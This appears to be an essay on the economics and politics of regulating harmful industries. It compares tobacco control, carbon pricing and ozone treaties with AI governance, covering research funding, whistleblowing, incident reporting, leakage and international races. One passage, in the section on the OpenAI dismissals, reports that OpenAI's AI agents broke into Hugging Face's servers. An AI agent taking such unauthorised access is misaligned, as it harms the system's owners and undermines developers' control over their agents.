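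*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) examines research funding. The tobacco industry's research council boasted in 1986 that it had spent more than $130 million and produced nearly 2,600 papers. Most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco, and the lawyers who often controlled the funding rejected proposals that acknowledged the dangers of smoking. In a 1990 trial, jurors saw a list of the universities and medical schools the council had supported.

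Abdalla and Abdalla find that large technology companies are in a similar position to influence AI research. At least two of these companies have been top-level sponsors of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, every year since 2015. From 2015 to 2019, all but one of its workshops on ethics or fairness had an organiser with current or recent ties to such a company, and the exception featured four heads of AI from big banks.

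This shows that the field depends on the industry, but not that the money changed anyone's conclusions. If a fifth of potential organisers had such ties and each workshop picked five at random, two-thirds of workshops would have at least one organiser with ties. Leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" are more direct evidence of influence. Abdalla and Abdalla call the tobacco analogy imperfect and don't claim that the companies intend to distort research, because proof of intent in the tobacco case came only from litigation.

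The tobacco precedent favours largely separating researchers from industry money, as well as disclosing it. That would be difficult in AI safety, because the companies own the most capable models and much of the computing power needed to study them. An independent body could collect a compulsory fee from developers and choose which research to fund. AI companies also publish research on their own models' failures, which is nearly the opposite of what the tobacco industry's research council did, though they still decide what to publish.

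### The OpenAI dismissals

In October 2026 a dispute at OpenAI raised the question of whether the company had punished staff for sharing safety information. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported on 2 October that some of the material may have gone to an outside safety organisation. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), published a week later, gives both sides' accounts.

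OpenAI said an investigation had found that Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no details. Korbak said the company told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. OpenAI had itself brought in METR to investigate how its AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, and Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. The researchers' letter says Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

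The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Even if the researchers are, the case differs from tobacco because OpenAI disclosed the break-in in July and METR published a detailed report on it in late August, while the tobacco companies hid their research and destroyed documents. But whatever OpenAI's motive was, the dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking to evaluators, and the researchers said they feared this had already begun.

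The law offers limited protection to people who report AI dangers. California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, protects certain safety staff who report serious dangers to the state attorney general, a federal authority or responsible people inside the company. It doesn't list outside evaluators such as METR. Adding evaluators that a company has already hired would be a modest change, though the law would need an exception for details that could help an attacker.

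### Reporting incidents

For external harms, reports to a regulator are better than warnings to users, because a regulator can act on a near miss. The EU's AI Act and SB 53 both require such reports. As enacted, SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Developers will be tempted to hide incidents. Suppose reporting an incident would cost a developer $50 million in lawsuits and lost business, and the regulator has a 10 percent chance of discovering a hidden one. If discovery brings the same $50 million cost plus a fine, the fine must exceed $450 million for reporting to be cheaper on average. If whistleblower protections raise the chance of discovery to 50 percent, a fine of just over $50 million is enough. Protecting whistleblowers can therefore deter concealment as much as a much larger fine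 would, and it doesn't depend on the company being able to pay.

The number of incidents a developer reports would be a poor measure of safety. A developer that watches its models closely will find more incidents than one that doesn't, so a regulator that punished developers for reporting often would encourage them to stop looking. The regulator also has to check how developers monitor their models.

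### Why governments rarely choose what economists recommend

Companies also influence which instrument a government chooses. In 1975 the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock showed why firms might prefer a standard to a tax, or even to no regulation.

In the smoke example, a cap with free permits gave the firms the $1,500 that a tax would have given the government. A standard can do the same. Suppose forty identical firms make the original 80 units, and the government limits each firm's smoke so that it can make only 1.25 units instead of two. Each firm then earns a profit of $37.50 where it earned nothing before. (Where firms have already paid for their factories, a tax can also cause them losses until some leave the industry.)

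The profit lasts only if new firms stay out. If they could enter under the same limit, 24 would do so. Total output would then return to 80, the price would return to $20, and the smoke would return too. Existing firms therefore have a reason to support tougher rules for new plants than for old ones.

In *The Positive Political Economy of Instrument Choice in Environmental Policy*, Keohane, Revesz and Stavins (1997) found this pattern across American pollution law, along with the preference for standards and free permits that Goulder and Parry later noted. Stricter rules for new plants can increase pollution by keeping old, dirty plants open longer. Keohane and colleagues describe a political market in which firms, environmental groups, workers and consumers seek support for policies and legislators supply it. Small groups with a lot at stake tend to do well. In the 1980s, for example, American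 peanut quotas and price supports cost each consumer $1.23 a year and brought each peanut farmer $11,100.

The theory is better developed than the evidence for it. The study Fullerton cites found that limits on cotton dust raised textile companies' share prices, but Keohane and colleagues report that a more comprehensive study found the opposite. They also note that Europe used environmental taxes much more than tradable permits, which is hard to explain by firms' interests alone.

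### Philip Morris and the 2009 Act

The Tobacco Control Act became law in June 2009, a month after the appeals court upheld the fraud ruling. Philip Morris had lobbied for it, while its main rivals opposed it. Philip Morris held about half of the American cigarette market, helped by its Marlboro brand, and critics called the law the "Marlboro Monopoly Act".

This is roughly what Buchanan and Tullock's argument predicts. Limits on advertising make it harder for a smaller brand to catch up with the leader, and product authorisation rules burden new products more than old ones. The law did threaten Philip Morris by banning words such as "light" and letting the FDA reduce nicotine to non-addictive levels. But Marlboro Light became Marlboro Gold, and DeCicca and colleagues report that the affected brands kept their market shares. No rule cutting nicotine to such levels had taken effect by 2026.

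Philip Morris's support for the law suggests that the company expected to do better with it than without it, and that the parts protecting existing products deserved more scrutiny than they got. But it doesn't show that the law was bad for the public. Many health organisations also supported the law, and Philip Morris may have wanted to repair its reputation as well.

### Do frontier developers want shelter or common rules?

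Zephyr Teachout, a law professor, makes a similar charge against AI companies in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026). She argues that they warn of catastrophe while asking for measures that would free them from ordinary law. These include a federal block on state AI laws, a special regulator for AI and an exemption from the antitrust laws that stop competitors from colluding. She writes that the industry could control a single new regulator more easily than state attorneys general and private plaintiffs across the country. She would strengthen existing law and add safety rules.

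One reply is that a company in a race may need a common rule before it can act carefully without losing business. Suppose two developers could each delay a model for testing. If both delay, each gains $3 billion from the lower risk of an accident, and if only one does, each gains half as much. Delay costs a developer $2 billion, plus another $6 billion in business lost to its rival if it delays alone. Each gains a net $1 billion if both delay, but each does better by not delaying, whatever the other does. A developer could therefore sincerely ask for a law requiring delay while refusing to delay alone. Such a law would also make people outside the industry safer, which the cigarette companies' savings on advertising did not.

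This is a good argument for a compulsory minimum standard, but not for the exemptions Teachout objects to. A law requiring both developers to delay would work without shielding either from lawsuits. It would also remove much of the need for them to negotiate one privately. The 1953 agreement is a reason to keep any antitrust exemption narrow, because the tobacco companies also agreed to restrain themselves, in their case by not competing on safety. An exemption could let developers share test methods and security warnings, but not agree on what to tell the public.

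Teachout relies too heavily on existing law to deter investors. She argues that investors won't fund a product that carries high liability, or a company that discloses a risk of destroying civilisation. Two months later, investors bought tens of billions of dollars of shares in Anthropic, whose leaders have long warned about catastrophic risk. The judgment-proof problem helps explain why, since shareholders can lose only what they invested.

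Whether a rule protects established companies depends on its details. SB 53 places its heaviest duties on large developers, so it does little to keep small competitors out. Requiring every developer to hold a costly licence would be a much greater barrier. The Senate's draft AI bill would override state laws, as the cigarette labelling law did in 1965. That law required a weak warning when stronger ones were in prospect, and it stopped states from requiring stronger ones themselves. Congress could avoid repeating this by setting a federal minimum and leaving states free to require more.

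## Avoidance across borders and international agreements

A rule in one state or country can push the regulated activity to places the rule doesn't reach, which economists call leakage. Suppose a country taxes carbon and its steelworks cut their emissions by 100 tonnes, partly because customers switch to foreign steel. If foreign steelworks then emit 50 tonnes more, the leakage rate is 50 percent and world emissions fall by only 50 tonnes. If the cut cost the country $2,000, that is $20 per tonne cut at home but $40 per tonne cut worldwide. If the foreign steelworks emitted twice as much to make the same steel, their emissions would rise by 100 tonnes and world emissions wouldn't fall at all.

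How much leakage matters to the country depends on where the harm falls. Soot settles near the chimney, so the country's own residents still get the full benefit of the 100-tonne cut. Carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted, so they benefit from a net cut of only 50 tonnes. Smokers who buy cigarettes across the border bring them home to smoke, so the harm stays in the home state, which also loses the tax.

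### Cigarettes from the next state

At the start of 2018, cigarette taxes differed by at least $1 a pack across 32 borders between American states. The gap between Washington, D.C., and Virginia was $4.20 a pack, or $42 on a ten-pack carton. DeCicca and colleagues cite estimates that cross-border purchases make up 8.5 to 21 percent of American cigarette sales.

When a state raises its cigarette tax, taxed sales fall much more than smoking does. Stehr found an elasticity of −1.1 for taxed sales and only −0.38 for smoking reported in surveys. If both figures are accurate, about two-thirds of the fall in sales came from smokers who bought cigarettes elsewhere. But the comparison is rough, because smokers report smoking only about half as many cigarettes as appear in tax records.

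Lovenheim used data from 1992 to 2002 on how far smokers lived from a cheaper state. On average, a price rise in the home state hardly changed how much people smoked. He estimated that without cross-border shopping, the price elasticity would have been between −0.4 and −0.5. Some of the weak response to state taxes may therefore be due to smokers buying in cheaper states rather than being indifferent to price, and a national tax could reduce smoking more than studies of state taxes suggest. Bishop concludes that the states with low taxes have most of the power to reduce smoking.

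Crossing a border to avoid the tax also wastes time and petrol. DeCicca, Kenkel and Liu counted that waste as a cost of the tax and estimated that cigarette taxes were 20 percent too high on average. Smokers who make the trip tend to stock up, which may lead them to smoke more.

Online cigarette sales were once another gap, which the United States closed without pursuing individual smokers. In 2005, FedEx and UPS agreed to stop delivering cigarettes from websites, and the major card companies agreed to stop processing the payments. A 2010 law then barred the postal service from carrying cigarettes. The trade nearly disappeared because every seller depended on a few delivery and payment companies.

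Smuggling between countries is harder to stop, particularly when manufacturers profit from it. In the early 1990s, smugglers brought so many untaxed Canadian cigarettes back from the United States that Canada cut its cigarette taxes in 1994. Two Canadian manufacturers pleaded guilty to a related offence in 2008 and agreed to pay up to C$1.15 billion.

### Carbon and the European border charge

Economists expected carbon prices to cause more leakage than they have found so far. In a 2014 review of simulations, Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion found an average predicted leakage rate of 14 percent. But in a 2019 paper, Helene Naegele and Aleksandar Zaklan examined actual trade in European manufactured goods and found no evidence that the EU's emissions trading scheme had caused any leakage. This is only partly reassuring, because the carbon price was low for most of that period and factories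 received many of their permits free.

Electricity moves across borders more easily than steel, and Harrison Fell and Peter Maniloff found in 2018 that the permit scheme in the north-eastern United States had shifted some generation to Pennsylvania and Ohio. This makes the scheme's success harder to measure. If the scheme raised emissions in neighbouring states, comparing its members with those states exaggerates its effect.

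The EU responds by charging importers for the carbon emitted in producing their goods. Its carbon border adjustment mechanism covers cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Importers have owed the charge since 1 January 2026, and under rules amended in 2025 they will start buying certificates in February 2027 to pay it. They can deduct any carbon price already paid in the country of origin, which gives foreign governments a reason to tax carbon themselves and keep the money.

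The charge is tiny at first because European factories still get most of their permits free. If a permit costs €80 and making a tonne of steel emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide, the full charge would be €160. For 2026, the EU charges for only 2.5 percent of those emissions, or €4, if the producer matches the EU's benchmark. The share reaches 100 percent in 2034, when the free permits for these industries end.

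Some leakage will remain even then. European exporters pay the carbon price but get no refund when they compete abroad. A foreign company with one clean steelworks and one dirty one can send the clean steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere. And if Europe burns less coal and gas, the world price falls and other countries burn more.

### Two kinds of treaty

The World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, in force since 2005, has more than 180 members. They agree to put large warnings on packs, restrict advertising, protect people from smoke and use taxes to reduce smoking. The convention has no penalties and hardly needs them, because a country that reduces smoking keeps nearly all the benefit. Such a treaty mostly helps health ministries learn from each other and resist the tobacco industry at home.

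It is unclear how much the convention itself has achieved. Shannon Gravely and colleagues reported in 2017 that smoking fell further in countries that had fully adopted more of its main measures, but Steven Hoffman and colleagues found in 2019 that world cigarette consumption had not fallen any faster after the convention than before. Both findings can be right if the countries that adopted the measures would have done so anyway. Within tobacco control, countries depend on each other most to stop smuggling, yet a separate protocol on smuggling, in force since 2018, has far fewer members than the convention.

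The Montreal Protocol of 1987 dealt with a harm that countries share. Chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans were destroying the ozone layer, which protects everyone from ultraviolet light, and the damage was the same whichever country released them. In a hypothetical world of ten identical countries, giving up the chemicals costs a country $3 billion and brings each of the ten, itself included, a benefit of $1 billion. If all of them act, each gains $7 billion. But a country that acts alone loses $2 billion, so each would rather leave it to the others.

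The protocol's members banned trade in the chemicals with countries outside it. If losing a trading partner this way costs a country $500 million, then once seven countries have joined, an eighth loses $3.5 billion by staying out. Joining costs it only $3 billion, made up of $1 billion in lost trade with the two countries still outside and the net $2 billion cost of giving up the chemicals. It therefore joins, and the last two have even more reason to. With only six members, the next country would still stay out. The real protocol could take effect only after countries accounting for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it.

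Richer members also paid for poorer ones to switch and gave them ten extra years. DuPont, the largest manufacturer of the chemicals, could profit from selling the substitutes that were becoming available. The real problem was also easier than the ten-country example, because American officials estimated that the United States would gain far more than it spent even if no other country acted. Every country eventually joined, and the ozone layer is recovering.

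Scientists could detect violations from a distance. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned chemical had been rising for years. Researchers used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after China tightened enforcement.

Tobacco regulation is the weaker of the two models for a risk that crosses every border. Neglecting smoking kills mostly a country's own people, but if a country lets a developer lose control of a powerful AI system, careful countries may suffer as much as careless ones. The tobacco convention suits AI harms that stay mostly within one country, such as children's dependence on chatbots. For those harms, differences between national rules are useful because governments can see which rules work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the loss of such experiments among the costs of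 international coordination, along with limits on sovereignty and slow negotiations.

### What can move in AI

Faivre and Cen warn that taxes on electricity or water may lead AI companies to look for the cheapest jurisdiction and move their computation abroad. Some parts of the business can move much more easily than others.

| Activity | How easily it moves | What a government can still control |
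|---|---|---|
| Running an existing data centre | Hardly at all | Its power supply and permits |
| Building a new one | To anywhere with enough power | Exports of chips |
| Training a model | To any data centre with enough chips | Exports and rental of chips |
| Copying a finished model | Within minutes | Security before the copy leaves |
| Selling to local customers | Hardly at all | Access to the market |

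A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are a file that can be sent abroad without a customs inspection. A trillion weights at one byte each would take up one terabyte, which a 10-gigabit connection can send in about 13 minutes. The EU applies its AI Act to foreign developers who sell there, because their customers stay in the EU wherever the model is developed. Rules on sale can protect users from a bad chatbot, but they can't prevent an accident during training in another country.

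A border charge has the same limit. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest that a tax on automation in one country could push automation offshore, which strengthens the case for international coordination or for border charges like those on carbon. Governments could tax foreign AI services bought by local customers, as many already do with digital services. But for ordinary imports, customs officials would have to know how many of the tasks involved in producing a shirt or an insurance policy were done by AI. Import charges also don't address the risks from dangerous models that are never imported.

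Chips offer a better point of control. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of those chips. Jensen and colleagues note that a supplier with market power can influence how much care developers take. It could, for example, sell only to companies that accept inspection. Parcel and card companies shut down online cigarette sales in a similar way.

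The control is imperfect, though. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. China is also building its own chip industry. As developers learn to train models with less compute, each smuggled chip becomes more useful.

### When countries race

Governments may also hold back from regulating because they fear a foreign rival. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a paper on artificial general intelligence, treats this as a prisoner's dilemma. Each country's payoff is

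*U* = *m*(own) − *ψ* × *m*(rival),

where *m* is AI capability and *ψ* is a positive number that measures rivalry. If safety work slows capability growth, each country does as little of it as it can, although the world would be better off with more. The formula makes this result almost inevitable, because a disaster doesn't reduce anyone's payoff. Even with *ψ* at zero, a country would cut safety to the minimum.

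A country might pause AI development alone if it counted the danger to itself. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models how high the risk must be for a country to pause even if its rival doesn't. Suppose pausing alone would cost a country $2 trillion in lost advantage, and a disaster would cost it $100 trillion and the world $400 trillion. If continuing adds 3 percentage points to the chance of a disaster, the country's expected loss is $3 trillion, so it should pause whatever its rival does. If continuing adds only 1 point, the country's expected loss is $1 trillion and it continues, although the world's expected loss is $4 trillion. An agreement is most valuable in the second case. Governments that disagree about the probability will also disagree about which case they are in.

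Foreign competition can change which domestic rule is best. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) considers a leading country that tries to slow its own AI development while a follower races. With no rival, the leader's developers would coordinate on using 0.06 percent of their compute for research, and the chance of a catastrophe would be 6 percent. But at that pace, the follower would overtake them after about 13.6 months.

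The paper also tests a ceiling on risk, which slows development just enough to keep the danger at a fixed level, and a rule that researchers may use only models that are some months old. If the follower is ignored, these lower the chance of a catastrophe from 75 percent to 65 and 68 percent respectively. They do badly once the follower is included, because they delay the leader late in the race, when models are most capable and each month is most dangerous. Fixing the shares of compute for research and safety from the start spreads the delay out. The percentages depend on the paper's assumptions, but the effect of timing is a reason to begin restraint early, preferably with the rival's agreement.

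### What governments have agreed so far

The Paris Call, a declaration that governments and companies signed in Paris on 9 November 2026, is not legally binding. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, but neither the United States nor China. Developers promise to disclose known risks and to build ways of shutting down models they control. They will support independent testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signatories merely recognise the value of doing more to share reports of serious incidents. The declaration has no deadlines, penalties or trade limits. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French group CeSIA says the declaration lacks means of enforcement.

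The United States and China agreed in May 2026 to resume talks on AI (Caixin Global, 2026). ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep powerful models away from nonstate actors. This kind of agreement is easier to reach because each country gains from securing its own models whatever the other does. Neither government appears to have published a commitment to limit training, accept inspections or hold back a model.
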